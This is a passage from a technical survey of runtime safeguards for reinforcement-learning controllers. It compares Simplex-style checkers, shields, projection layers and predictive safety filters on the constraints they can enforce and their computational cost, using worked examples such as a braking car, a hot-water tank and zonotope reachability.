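Black-Box Simplex and the original system both kept four aircraft safe, but the original forced much larger detours. In a test with seven aircraft, the original system let two of them come within 277 feet of each other, well under the usual 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex prevented collisions with the distance limit set at 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet, and changing the limit required no retraining. In the largest group, the aircraft settled into something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

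These are single scenarios in which the decision module's model matched the simulated aircraft, so they illustrate the mechanism better than they measure its reliability. It is also unclear whether the simulation is fast enough. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one processor could simulate roughly 7 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft in the 2 seconds between decisions. Longer manoeuvres would need faster code or several processors.

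### What can sit inside the checker

The simplest checker is a rollout, a simulation of the proposed action followed by the fallback. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses a checker that simulates one step of the learned policy and then up to N steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action as soon as the simulated machine reaches a set of states where engineers know how to keep it safe, such as standing still for a walking robot. It rejects the action if the machine breaks a constraint first or the N steps run out.

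When the checker rejects an action, the backup policy chooses a replacement based on the current state, whereas Black-Box Simplex replays a stored command. The safety proofs are otherwise much the same. If the current state is recoverable, either the checker has confirmed that the policy's action leads to another recoverable state, or the backup policy takes a step along a route known to work.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that has to move right while balancing a pole. On runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was perfectly safe without the shield, which only slowed it down. On runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy spent almost all its time in unsafe states, while the shielded one stayed safe throughout. The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because Bastani computed the final safe set using a polynomial approximation of the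 cart's equations.

Rollouts follow a single predicted path. When the state or the model is uncertain, reachability analysis tracks a set of possible states, and the checker accepts an action only if the whole set stays safe. Suppose the car's speed sensor is accurate to 0.1 m/s. At a reading of 4 m/s, an acceleration of −1 m/s² is safe if the reading is exact. But the true speed could be 4.1 m/s, in which case the car would end the step with 3.08 m left and need 3.24 m to stop, so the checker has to reject −1 m/s².

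Mehmood and colleagues represented such sets as zonotopes, which are shapes made by stretching and shearing a box. A computer can move these shapes through linear equations quickly. For the seven robots, with 28 state variables in total, the computation took about 1.5 milliseconds with sensor errors and 2 milliseconds with a disturbance at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) applies the idea to a model learned from data. Its method accepts states from which the backup policy can recover with high probability.

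For machines with a finite number of states and actions, a program can work out all the checker's answers in advance. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, starting from rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen over time. Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. Each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

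The program translates the rules into an automaton, a graph whose states record the relevant history, such as how long the valve has been open. It combines this graph with a rough model of the tank to form a game with 602 states, in which the controller sets the valve and an opponent picks the flows. The program then works backwards from the forbidden states, marking every state from which the opponent can force a violation, until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state.

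The resulting shield accounts for future levels without any simulation at run time. It does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would raise the level from 93 to 99, and starting any higher could fill the tank. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since three seconds of outflow with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

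Alshiekh and colleagues can also place the shield before the learner, where it gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) extend shielding to limits on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They prove that the shield has to remember the last two positions for an acceleration limit and the last three for a jerk limit.

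When no action is certain to be safe, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls an action safe if it leaves some way to keep the probability of an accident within the next h steps below a threshold. The shield applies this threshold anew at every step, which weakens the guarantee. In one example, the risk over four steps must not exceed 10%, and a policy can take a risky action once without exceeding that limit. The shield permits that action at every step, so a policy that keeps taking it will exceed the limit.

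A theorem prover can also do most of the checking in advance. An engineer writes down the equations of motion and a condition on the action, and the prover verifies that any action meeting the condition keeps the machine safe. At run time, a monitor only has to evaluate the condition. For the car, the condition would be the braking inequality that led to a² + 18a + 16 ≤ 0, written for any distance and speed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* credits Fulton and Platzer with using a theorem prover this way.

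### Choosing the fallback

After a rejection, most published safeguards either run a fixed fallback controller or draw random actions until one passes, according to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025). Neither method accounts for how well the replacement action serves the task. The choice of replacement matters even for the car. The table shows what happens half a second after the checker rejects +1 m/s² at 5 m and 4 m/s. The distance to spare is what would remain after full braking.

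| Replacement | Acceleration | Speed | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | −2 m/s² | 3.00 m/s | 1.00 m |
| Random safe action | −2 to −0.94 m/s² | 3.00 to 3.53 m/s | 0 to 1.00 m |
| Nearest accepted of nine evenly spaced samples | −1 m/s² | 3.50 m/s | 0.06 m |
| Projection, for comparison | −0.94 m/s² | 3.53 m/s | 0 m |

Full braking loses the most speed, but it needs no search and keeps the largest margin. A random draw needs about four calls to the checker on average for the car. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020) samples whole motion plans, checks them against reachable sets computed in advance, and takes the accepted plan nearest to the proposal. Every plan ends in a braking manoeuvre, so if no sample passes, the robot can safely continue with its previous plan.

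Sampling becomes harder when a plan contains a separate action for each of several time steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) instead computes the gradient of the collision check and uses it to steer the plan away from collisions, so its checker provides more information than a yes or no.

When there are finitely many actions, the learner can help choose by ranking several of them. In Alshiekh and colleagues' method, the shield executes the highest-ranked safe action. If none of the ranked actions is safe, the shield picks another safe action, which may not resemble any of them.

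For machines without an obvious emergency stop, Bastani uses reinforcement learning to train a recovery policy that brings the machine to rest. This policy needs no proof, because the checker simulates it before every use. The recovery policy made a large difference on the cart. When Bastani instead used a backup that could only balance the pole near a standstill, the shielded cart stayed safe but hardly moved, because the checker rejected any action that would have taken it outside the small region where that backup worked.

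If the machine enters an unrecoverable state, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a last resort, such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action available.

### Needless intervention

A checker can reject safe actions. If the car was really moving at 4 m/s, the uncertain speed reading caused one such rejection. A short rollout can cause another, much as a short horizon made the predictive safety filter too cautious. If the simulation ends before the car has stopped, the checker rejects the action even when the wall is 100 m away.

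Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, but only relative to its model. If the inflow of a particular tank never exceeds 1 litre per second, the valve could safely open at 96 litres. The shield would still block the valve from opening above 93 litres, because the model allows for an inflow of 2 litres per second. A more precise model would remove this kind of intervention but would require solving a larger game.

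Weak fallbacks also cause needless interventions. If the fallback can only brake, the checker has to reject any action that could be followed safely by a swerve but not by braking. A better recovery policy or a choice of fallbacks helps. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) checks each proposed action against several candidate fallback controllers.

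Miller and colleagues use reinforcement learning to decide when to switch. The learner picks a controller at every step and earns a reward for using the untrusted one, and the rewards are modified to account for violations. They prove that an optimal switching policy under these rewards is safe if its total reward is not negative. In most of their simulated vehicle scenarios, the learned rule used the untrusted controller more than existing switching rules did.

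### Chattering between controllers

Chattering is rapid switching between the policy and the fallback. It tends to occur near the edge of the safe region, where the fallback makes the state just safe enough for the policy to take over and cause the next rejection. Suppose the car's policy proposes +1 at every step, starting from 5 m and 4 m/s. The checker rejects the first three proposals, and the fallback's full braking slows the car to 1 m/s at 1.25 m from the wall. The checker accepts the fourth proposal because the car could still stop 6 cm from the wall afterward. The car speeds up to 1.5 m/s, and the checker rejects every further proposal, so the fallback brakes the car to a stop 6 cm from the wall and keeps it there.

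One remedy is a minimum dwell time, during which the fallback keeps control after each switch. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses one to make sure the system has settled before the advanced controller returns. The dwell time also addresses a more serious danger, since rapid switching between two stable controllers can make the combined system unstable. *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that lengthening the dwell time prevents excessive switching but slows the system's response.

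Another remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. If the car's policy could regain control only with a proposal that left half a metre to spare, the fourth proposal would fail, and the car would stop smoothly 1 m from the wall before creeping forward. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* likewise returns control only once the state is well inside the fallback's safe region.

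*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) bases switching back from the fallback on a forecast. It requires, among other things, that the safety margin be at least m times its current change per step, which makes a new intervention within m steps unlikely. The forecast can be rough because the forward switch still protects the system if the forecast is wrong. A stricter condition could rule out early interventions altogether, but it might leave the fallback in control longer than necessary.

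Waiting and hysteresis don't help a policy that keeps proposing the same blocked route. Jin and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid maze, then put new obstacles across its path. A shield that replaced every unsafe move with a stop prevented collisions, but the agent never reached the goal. Their shield checks the policy several steps ahead. If it finds a problem, it uses a model of the maze to search for a better route that it would allow. With a one-step look-ahead, the agent reached the goal in about 6% more steps than the shortest safe route.

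In a second maze, a gate on the agent's usual path stayed closed until the third time step. The simple stopping shield did better than the predictive one because the gate opened while the agent waited in front of it.

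## Which constraints can each one handle?

Projecting an action also tests whether it is safe, because projection leaves a safe action unchanged. But a yes-or-no test can find the closest safe action only by searching, as the repeated midpoint tests did to locate the braking car's limit.

Krasowski and colleagues write projection as

minimize dist(a, p) subject to φ(s, a) = 1,

where φ is the yes-or-no check. The formula covers any safe action set, but φ has no slope that could lead a solver toward the set. Designers therefore usually replace φ with explicit functions that must not exceed zero. Without such functions, the search becomes harder with every action dimension. If the safe range of each joint covers half of its full range, one random action in 64 is safe for a six-joint arm. For a machine with 20 joints, about one in a million is.

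Testing can be hard too, because reachability analysis requires checking whether one set lies inside another. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) notes that this problem is co-NP complete if both sets are zonotopes, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The paper uses a stricter condition that a linear program can test, but this condition rejects some sets that do fit.

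### What a checker can test

A checker can run any procedure that returns an answer before the machine has to act, including a simulator full of lookup tables or an old program whose developers are no longer available.

A constraint may also be a discrete rule. If a car's actions are "change to the left lane", "keep lane" and "pull over", there is no natural way to measure which of the first two is closer to "pull over". Krasowski and colleagues warn that a distance may not exist for discrete actions. All eight projection methods in their overview of general-purpose methods use continuous actions. Several of the methods that replace unsafe actions or limit the learner to safe ones use discrete actions, and some of these verify safety with automata or theorem provers.

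Rules about time, such as the three-second rule for the water tank's valve, also suit a checker, although the time needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states. A layer can handle some of these rules too. The overview lists a method by Li and colleagues that derives a barrier function from a temporal-logic formula and uses it to project a robot arm's actions.

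Some requirements are impossible for any safeguard to guarantee. No safeguard can ensure that a car is never in a collision, for example, because another driver can hit it while it is parked. Engineers therefore often require only that the car not be at fault in a collision.

### What a layer needs

A layer needs the constraint in a form its solver can use. The table lists what each layer from the earlier sections requires.

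| Layer | What the engineer must supply |
|---|---|
| Quadratic program | Limits that are linear in the action, given the current state |
| Convex program | Limits that together allow a convex set of actions |
| Barrier function | A function h with a known gradient, and dynamics in which the action enters linearly |
| Predictive safety filter | An explicit model of the motion, normally differentiable, and a terminal safe set |

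Whether the action enters the dynamics linearly can depend on how the engineer defines the action. A simple model of a car gives its turning rate as v·tan(δ)/L, where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. The action does not enter linearly if the policy chooses v and δ, but it does if the policy chooses v and the turning rate. The steering angle can then be calculated from those two values.

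Moving obstacles are difficult for both barrier functions and predictive filters. Krasowski and colleagues note that the barrier function h becomes harder to find, and that a predictive filter's terminal set may have to change with time. They know of no straightforward way to keep the safety guarantee in that case.

A differentiable simulator can also supply the constraint for a safety layer. In *Only Project Once*, Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026) enforced aircraft design limits that neural networks had to evaluate, and every final design in their test met the limits. They say that all projection-based methods require differentiability. If an old program provides no derivatives, an engineer can estimate them by rerunning it with each action dimension slightly changed in turn. This fails if the program only returns yes or no.

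### Two safe ranges around an obstacle

Take again the car heading for a post in the middle of the road. Steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the safe values are

[−1, −0.4] and [0.4, 1].

A checker handles this set without difficulty. It accepts −0.5 and 0.7 and rejects 0.01.

Projection sends 0.01 to 0.4 and −0.01 to −0.4, so a change of 0.02 in the proposal changes the executed action by 0.8. If the policy's output fluctuates around zero, the car swerves right at one step and left at the next. Each swerve is safe on its own, but together they may waste the room the car has left. The derivative does not indicate that a jump is near, because it is zero for every unsafe proposal except 0, where it does not exist.

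Any safeguard that leaves all safe actions unchanged has to jump somewhere here, whatever algorithm it uses. A continuous function that leaves both −0.4 and 0.4 unchanged must also output every value in between, including 0, which hits the post. A checker with a stored command of −0.7 replaces both 0.01 and −0.01 with −0.7, but its output jumps between 0.39, which it also replaces, and 0.4, which it passes. Walter and colleagues require their safeguards to be continuous everywhere and represent all their sets as closed convex sets.

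Keeping only a convex part of the safe set avoids the jump, and Markgraf and colleagues add that a convex part is simple to describe and compute with. In this example, the largest convex part is one of the two ranges. The smallest convex set that contains both ranges is the whole interval from −1 to 1, which includes the post.

If the designer keeps only the right-hand range, a safe proposal of −0.5 becomes 0.4. We can measure the loss by assuming that the ideal steering value is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and that the car loses one point per unit of deviation from it.

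| Safe actions kept | Ideal actions that the layer changes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both ranges | 40% | 0.08 |
| Right-hand range only | 70% | 0.49 |

Discarding one range makes the average loss about six times as large. The loss is small if going right is nearly always better on that road, and larger if the destination is on the left.

The designer could instead project onto each range separately and take the closer result. This recovers the lower loss but brings back the jump. It also scales badly, since a plan that passes three posts can take eight routes and one that passes ten can take 1,024.

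### Equality constraints

Projection has a clear advantage when actions must satisfy an equation. Suppose two generators must together supply exactly the demand, so that a₁ + a₂ = 1. If the policy proposes (0.7, 0.5), the total is 0.2 too high, and projection returns (0.6, 0.4). For any set of independent linear equations Ea = d, the closest point has a formula:

a = p − Eᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹(Ep − d).

A checker would reject almost every random proposal, because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have zero probability of adding up to exactly 1. Even with a tolerance of 0.001, only about one pair in 500 passes. If three separate pairs of generators each had to meet such a condition, about one random proposal in 125 million would pass. A rejection would not show whether the total was too high or too low, while the projection supplies the corrected numbers.

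An engineer can sometimes remove an equation such as a₁ + a₂ = 1 before the checker runs. The policy chooses only a₁, a line of code sets a₂ to 1 − a₁, and the checker tests only the remaining limits. DC3, a method that Donti, Rolnick and Kolter published in 2021, does this inside a neural network. The network predicts some of the variables, and a solver computes the rest from the equations. The engineer has to know which variables the equations determine.

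The equations of motion are equality constraints in a predictive safety filter, because the planned states have to follow from the planned actions. A checker that runs a simulation doesn't need these constraints, because it receives only the actions and computes the states from them.

### What layers for nonconvex constraints guarantee

Several recent layers accept nonconvex constraints. Nguyen and Donti (2025), in *FSNet*, start from the network's output and reduce a measure of the total violation,

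V(a) = ‖h(a)‖² + ‖max(g(a), 0)‖²,

where the constraints are h(a) = 0 and g(a) ≤ 0. In the simplest version, the layer repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which V falls fastest.

The guarantee depends on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires a constant μ > 0 such that

‖∇V(a)‖² ≥ 2μ(V(a) − V_min)

for every a. In other words, V may be flat only where the violation is already as small as possible. If V is also smooth, with L as a bound on how quickly its gradient changes, each step multiplies the remaining violation by at most 1 − μ/L. The layer therefore approaches an allowed action exponentially fast, if one exists.

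The post breaks this condition. Its constraint is 0.16 − a² ≤ 0, so between the safe ranges V(a) = (0.16 − a²)². At a = 0 the gradient is zero but V is 0.0256, and no positive μ satisfies the inequality. In the unsafe range L is 1.28, and a step of size 1/L gives

a ← a(1.5 − 3.125a²).

Starting from 0.01, this rule takes 12 steps to get within 0.0001 of 0.4. Starting from −0.01, it goes to −0.4, so the jump remains, and starting from exactly 0, it never moves.

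The layer also isn't guaranteed to return the allowed action closest to the network's output. Nguyen and Donti encourage small corrections by adding a training penalty on the squared distance between the network's output and the corrected result.

The FSNet tests used nonconvex problems with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, made by adding sine and cosine terms to convex problems. FSNet left almost no constraint violation, even on some problems its theory doesn't cover. DC3 sometimes diverged.

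Aebersold and colleagues, who propose a competing method, found cases where FSNet did much worse. On a system with more equations than unknowns, which only one point satisfies, FSNet met the constraints in 51% of cases on average. On a power-grid problem with 576 constraints, it never met them, and two other recent methods did not converge. The competing method's largest violation there averaged 0.0015, compared with 0.0053 for DC3. The competing method trains the network with extra penalties on the constraints that a single projection step fails to repair.

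Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, tested a layer on a control problem. A unicycle robot had to drive to a target around an elliptical obstacle. The network produced a plan of ten steps, with 50 numbers in total, subject to 30 equations of motion and 50 inequalities. The layer repeatedly replaces the constraints with linear approximations and applies the correction

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r.

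Here r lists the current violations, J contains the slopes of the constraints, and ε > 0 damps the step. Without damping, the correction must move parallel to the boundaries of constraints that the plan already satisfies, and can get stuck before reaching the allowed set.

After 500 corrections per plan, the results on 100 starting positions were as follows. The excess cost is relative to a conventional solver.

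| Method | Average excess cost | Worst error in the equations of motion | Worst violation of the obstacle constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet++ | 1.4% | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| DC3 | 13.6% | 0 | 0.066 |
| Penalty in training only | 24.8% | 0.209 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ produced the best plans, but small violations remained. If a plan violates the equations of motion even slightly, a robot following its commands will not pass through exactly the planned positions, so the robot's clearance will not exactly match the plan either.

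Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation can become as small as desired, but they too assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which fails in their own test problem. Suppose a plan obeys the equations of motion and all the other limits but puts the robot at the exact centre of the obstacle at one step. The plan violates the obstacle constraint, but the constraint's slope there is zero in every direction, so the layer makes no correction. Such points caused little trouble in 100 trials, but that does not guarantee good results for every state.

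*DiffSlack* (2026) describes another approach, Homeomorphic Projection, which trains an invertible network to map the constraint set onto a ball. It then finds an allowed point by bisection along the radius. The method can handle a curved set but not two separate steering ranges, because no continuous invertible map turns them into one ball.

### Derivatives of nonlinear plans

Frey, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, provide derivatives for planners of the kind used in predictive safety filters. Their software accepts nonlinear equations of motion and nonlinear limits on both states and actions. The derivative is certain to exist near a solution that meets three conditions:

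- the constraints that the solution touches have linearly independent gradients
- the cost curves upward in the directions that those constraints leave open
- every inequality that the solution touches actually pushes on it.

The last condition fails where a limit is just starting or ceasing to matter. Frey and colleagues handle such points by solving a slightly smoothed problem, in which limits affect the plan before it reaches them. The derivative is exact for the smoothed problem but approximate for the original. They also show that the solver must use exact second derivatives when it computes the sensitivity. In their test on a cart with a pendulum, a common approximation gave badly wrong results.

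Smoothing does not remove jumps between separate solutions. Frey and colleagues give the example

minimize (x − 1)(x + 1)x² − θx subject to −0.75 ≤ x ≤ 0.75.

At θ = 0 the problem has two equally good solutions, near −0.71 and 0.71. As θ rises past zero, the best solution jumps from the negative one to the positive one. A solver that starts at −1 can keep returning the negative solution until it disappears at θ ≈ 0.54. The result therefore depends on the starting guess as well as the problem.

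For the car and the post, this dependence can help, because a solver that starts each search from the previous plan tends to stay on the same side. But it may stay there after the other side has become better, and the derivative describes only small changes to the current route.

*Differentiable-by-design Nonlinear Optimization for Model Predictive Control* (Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros, 2025) addresses problems that have many equally good solutions close together. For example, if a cost depends only on the sum of two variables, every way of splitting a given sum between them is equally good. The method adds a term that favours the solution closest to the current one, then differentiates the modified problem. The resulting derivative matches the original derivative wherever the original exists. The method assumes that an allowed solution exists, and it still describes only nearby solutions.

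### Learning the safe ranges from a yes-or-no test

A learner can also use a yes-or-no test to find separate ranges of safe actions before it learns the task. *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (2023) trains a network by querying a model that outputs only whether an action is feasible. The network learned to generate actions across disconnected feasible sets in simulated path planning and grasping.

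*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) adds a policy that learns the task by choosing a code z. A generator takes the state and z and outputs an action. A perfect generator can produce every feasible action and no others, so the policy can pass the post on either side without a formula for either side.

If z ranges over an unbroken interval and the trained generator is a continuous network, its outputs for a given state also form an unbroken interval. A generator that reaches both −0.4 and 0.4 must also produce some steering values that would make the car hit the post, so the car still needs a safeguard after the generator.

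## What does each cost to compute?

A safeguard that can express a constraint may still be too slow to enforce it. Engineers may have to construct a safe set before the machine runs, the safeguard has to check or correct every action, a differentiable layer has to supply gradients during training, and someone has to write and tune the software. The computation needed for the first three tasks grows at very different rates as the machine becomes more complicated.

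| Computation | Growth with state dimensions | Growth with action dimensions | Growth with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set on a grid, in advance | Exponential | Up to exponential | Linear |
| Projection by quadratic program, every step | Only through building the constraints | Cubic | Linear |
| Predictive safety filter, every step | Cubic | Cubic | Linear |
| Simulation of an action and a fallback, every step | Usually quadratic or less | Usually linear | Linear |
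| Random search for a safe action, after a rejection | As for one check | Exponential | Linear per check |

### Building the safe set in advance

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the standard method for computing the largest control invariant set. It assigns each state x a value V(x), the smallest safety margin the machine will ever have if it acts as well as possible from x onward. In discrete time the value satisfies

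V(x) = min{ m(x), max over a of V(f(x, a)) },

where m(x) is the present margin, such as the distance to the wall, and f(x, a) is the next state. A program lays a grid over the states, starts with V = m and applies the rule to every grid point until the values settle. The safe set consists of the states where V is not negative. In continuous time the rule becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

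The method handles nonlinear motion and safe sets of any shape, but its grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the braking car's distance and speed need 10,000 points. A quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane has six state variables and needs 10¹² points, or four terabytes at four bytes each. A quadrotor that moves in three dimensions has twelve and would need 10²⁴ points, which is infeasible.

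A safe set can be stored as a compact shape instead of a grid. For their pendulum and planar quadrotor, Markgraf and colleagues used control invariant sets in the form of zonotopes, which are also used in reachability analysis. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_k called generators, and contains every point c + β₁g₁ + … + β_kg_k with each β between −1 and 1. In six dimensions, a zonotope with 20 generators takes only 126 numbers to store. However, zonotopes usually cover less than the largest safe set.

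Predictive safety filters and rollout checkers need even less preparation, because a small terminal set is enough, such as the states in which the machine is standing still. They do the remaining computation while the machine is running.

### Checking an action and correcting it

Testing an action takes less computation than finding the closest safe one. OptLayer's robot arm had six joints and 56 linear constraints, so testing one action takes 56 × 6 = 336 multiplications and 56 comparisons. An interior-point solver combines the 56 constraint rows into a 6 × 6 matrix at every iteration, which takes about 2,000 multiplications. Ten iterations take roughly 60 times as many multiplications as the test. The difference hardly matters for an arm, since a modern processor does either in well under a millisecond.

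Convex quadratic programs are considered easy to solve because each iteration takes on the order of mn² + n³ operations for n action dimensions and m constraints, and the number of iterations grows slowly with problem size.

A predictive safety filter has many more variables, about 240 for a horizon of 20 steps, 8 state variables and 4 action dimensions. A solver that ignored the problem's structure would need on the order of 240³, or 14 million, operations per iteration. Frey and colleagues use the fact that each planned state depends only on the state and action just before it. With their method, the number of operations per iteration grows as N(n_x + n_u)³, where N is the horizon and n_x and n_u are the numbers of state variables and action dimensions. Here that comes to about 35,000.

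The acados developers timed their software on batches of 128 such planning problems with linear motion and limits on the actions. The times below are for the whole batch, run on a processor without a graphics card.

| Problem | Solution only | Solution and gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, 8 state variables, 4 action dimensions | 8.6 ms | 21.0 ms |
| The same with tight action limits | 15.7 ms | 23.4 ms |
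| 100 steps | 29.3 ms | 68.2 ms |
| 16 state variables, 8 action dimensions | 19.7 ms | 40.7 ms |

Doubling the numbers of states and actions should in theory multiply the time by eight, but the time only slightly more than doubled. The cubic term probably dominates only in larger problems.

A rollout checker uses the plan supplied by the fallback, so it doesn't have to find one. Simulating 20 steps of a linear model of this size takes about 2,000 multiplications, less than a tenth of the number in one solver iteration. Tracking a zonotope of possible states takes more computation, because the model has to be applied to every generator. For seven robots with 28 state variables in total, Mehmood and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 milliseconds per check.

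### When the check itself is hard

After computing the possible next states, a checker may have to decide whether they all lie inside the safe set. The difficulty depends on how the program stores that set. If it has a list of inequalities n·x ≤ b, the zonotope fits exactly when

n·c + |n·g₁| + … + |n·g_k| ≤ b

for every inequality on the list. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) notes that checking against such a list takes polynomial time.

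If the safe set is itself a zonotope, stored as generators, the list of its sides can be very long. A zonotope with 20 generators can have up to 40 sides in two dimensions and 31,008 in six. With 40 generators in six dimensions, the maximum is about 1.3 million.

*On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* (Kulmburg and Althoff, 2021) proves that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete. A single point of the first zonotope that lies outside the second proves that the first does not fit, but there may be no comparably short proof that it does. The paper also gives exact algorithms that run in polynomial time if the dimension, or the number of generators of either zonotope, is fixed.

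*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes an exact method that lists the corners of one zonotope. Its running time grows roughly as the number of generators to the power d − 1 in d dimensions, so it can be slow even when the dimension is fixed. The paper also shows that the problem is W[1]-hard in the dimension. This means that an algorithm whose exponent did not grow with d would yield similarly fast algorithms for a large class of other problems, such as finding k mutually connected points in a network.

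Safeguards therefore rely on approximations, such as the stricter linear test that Walter and colleagues use. *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) describes the best-known approximation, by Sadraddini and Tedrake, as fast and consistently reliable. Markgraf and colleagues use a linear condition of this type, which holds if the inner zonotope's generators, and the offset between the two centres, are combinations of the outer zonotope's generators with sufficiently small weights.

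The weights become extra variables in the projection. If the reachable set has 8 generators and the safe set has 20, in six dimensions, the condition adds 20 × 9 = 180 unknowns and 54 equations to a projection that corrects only two motor commands. If the designer already has a zonotope of safe actions, the layer only has to keep the action inside it, which takes 20 unknowns and two equations.

Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff (2024), in *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, propose two random tests that quickly confirm or disprove containment with a certain probability. Because a confirmation is only probable, it cannot support a guarantee that the machine will never break a constraint.

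### Searching for a safe action with a checker

A checker that has rejected an action still needs something to execute. If it tries random actions and a fraction p of them is safe, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a 99% chance, it needs

k ≥ ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p),

which is about 4.6/p when p is small.

| Safe fraction of actions | Tries for a 99% chance |
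|---|---|
| 5% | 90 |
| 1 in 64 (six coordinates, each independently safe half the time) | 293 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 (twenty such coordinates) | 4.8 million |

If each check takes 2 ms and the machine acts every 0.1 s, there is time for 50 checks per action. With six coordinates, the chance of finding a safe action in that time is about 54%. Running the checks in parallel divides the time by the number of processors, but each additional coordinate doubles the work.

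The search also takes longest when the machine is in most danger. At 5 m from the wall and 4 m/s, about 27% of the car's accelerations are safe, and 15 tries give a 99% chance of finding one. At 4.1 m and the same speed, only accelerations below about −1.89 m/s² are safe. That is less than 3% of the range, so the same 99% chance requires about 160 tries.

Finding an action close to the policy's proposal is even harder. In six dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest sample takes about 2⁶ = 64 times as many samples.

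Black-Box Simplex keeps a command sequence that has already passed the check, so it doesn't have to search for a replacement when it rejects a command. A rejection requires no computation beyond the check itself, whether the robot has six joints or twenty.

### Sending gradients through the safeguard

Markgraf and colleagues compared training time with a projection in the policy and with one in the environment. They timed 10,000 training steps of TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy, on the same processor. They computed gradients through the projection with cvxpylayers, general-purpose software for differentiating convex programs.

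| Task | State variables | What the projection keeps inside a zonotope | Training time relative to the safeguard in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot among obstacles | 4 | The action | 3.56 |
| Pendulum | 2 | All possible next states | 6.04 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | All possible next states | 12.01 |
| Battery and heat pump in a building | 3 | All possible next states | 12.25 |

Training the quadrotor took about 12 times as long with the safeguard in the policy as with the safeguard in the environment. The point robot had the smallest increase because its projection only has to keep a point inside a set. The building had a slightly larger increase than the quadrotor despite having half as many state variables, so state dimension alone does not explain the other differences. Adding an intervention penalty to the environment version barely changed its training time.

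Markgraf and colleagues attribute the extra time to computing derivatives in cvxpylayers. But training with the safeguard in the policy also requires many more projections. Every update draws a batch of past experience and projects the actions for the whole batch, both to improve the actor and to calculate the critic's targets, whereas a safeguard in the environment needs only one projection for each action the machine takes.

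The acados timings support this explanation, since computing a solution and its gradient took only 1.5 to 2.4 times as long as computing the solution alone. A twelvefold increase therefore probably comes more from the additional projections and slow general-purpose software than from differentiation itself.

The extra cost ends with training. A deployed machine solves the same projection in either arrangement and needs no gradient.

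### Faster layers

*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a projection layer, Πnet, that separates the constraints into equations and simple limits, adding variables where necessary. For the two motors that share a power supply, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 becomes the equation s = a₁ + a₂ and the limit s ≤ 1. The layer then repeatedly projects onto the equations, which takes a matrix multiplication, and onto the limits, which only requires clipping each number. It computes gradients by implicit differentiation, so it does not have to store its iterations.

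Training a network with cvxpylayers took about 10 minutes on a benchmark with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. Training with Πnet for the same number of passes through the data took 28 seconds on a CPU and 4 seconds on a GPU.

The advantage depends on how many problems arrive at once. Grontas and colleagues also compared a trained network that ends in Πnet with OSQP, a conventional solver for quadratic programs. These are the median times:

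| Problem size | OSQP, one problem | Πnet, one problem | OSQP, 1,024 problems | Πnet, 1,024 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 variables, 100 constraints | 0.6 ms | 5.5 ms | 0.62 s | 0.013 s |
| 1,000 variables, 1,000 constraints | 60 ms | 6.3 ms | 62 s | 0.28 s |

A machine in operation solves one small problem at each step, and the conventional solver was about nine times faster at this. Training produces large batches of problems, which suit a layer that runs on a GPU.

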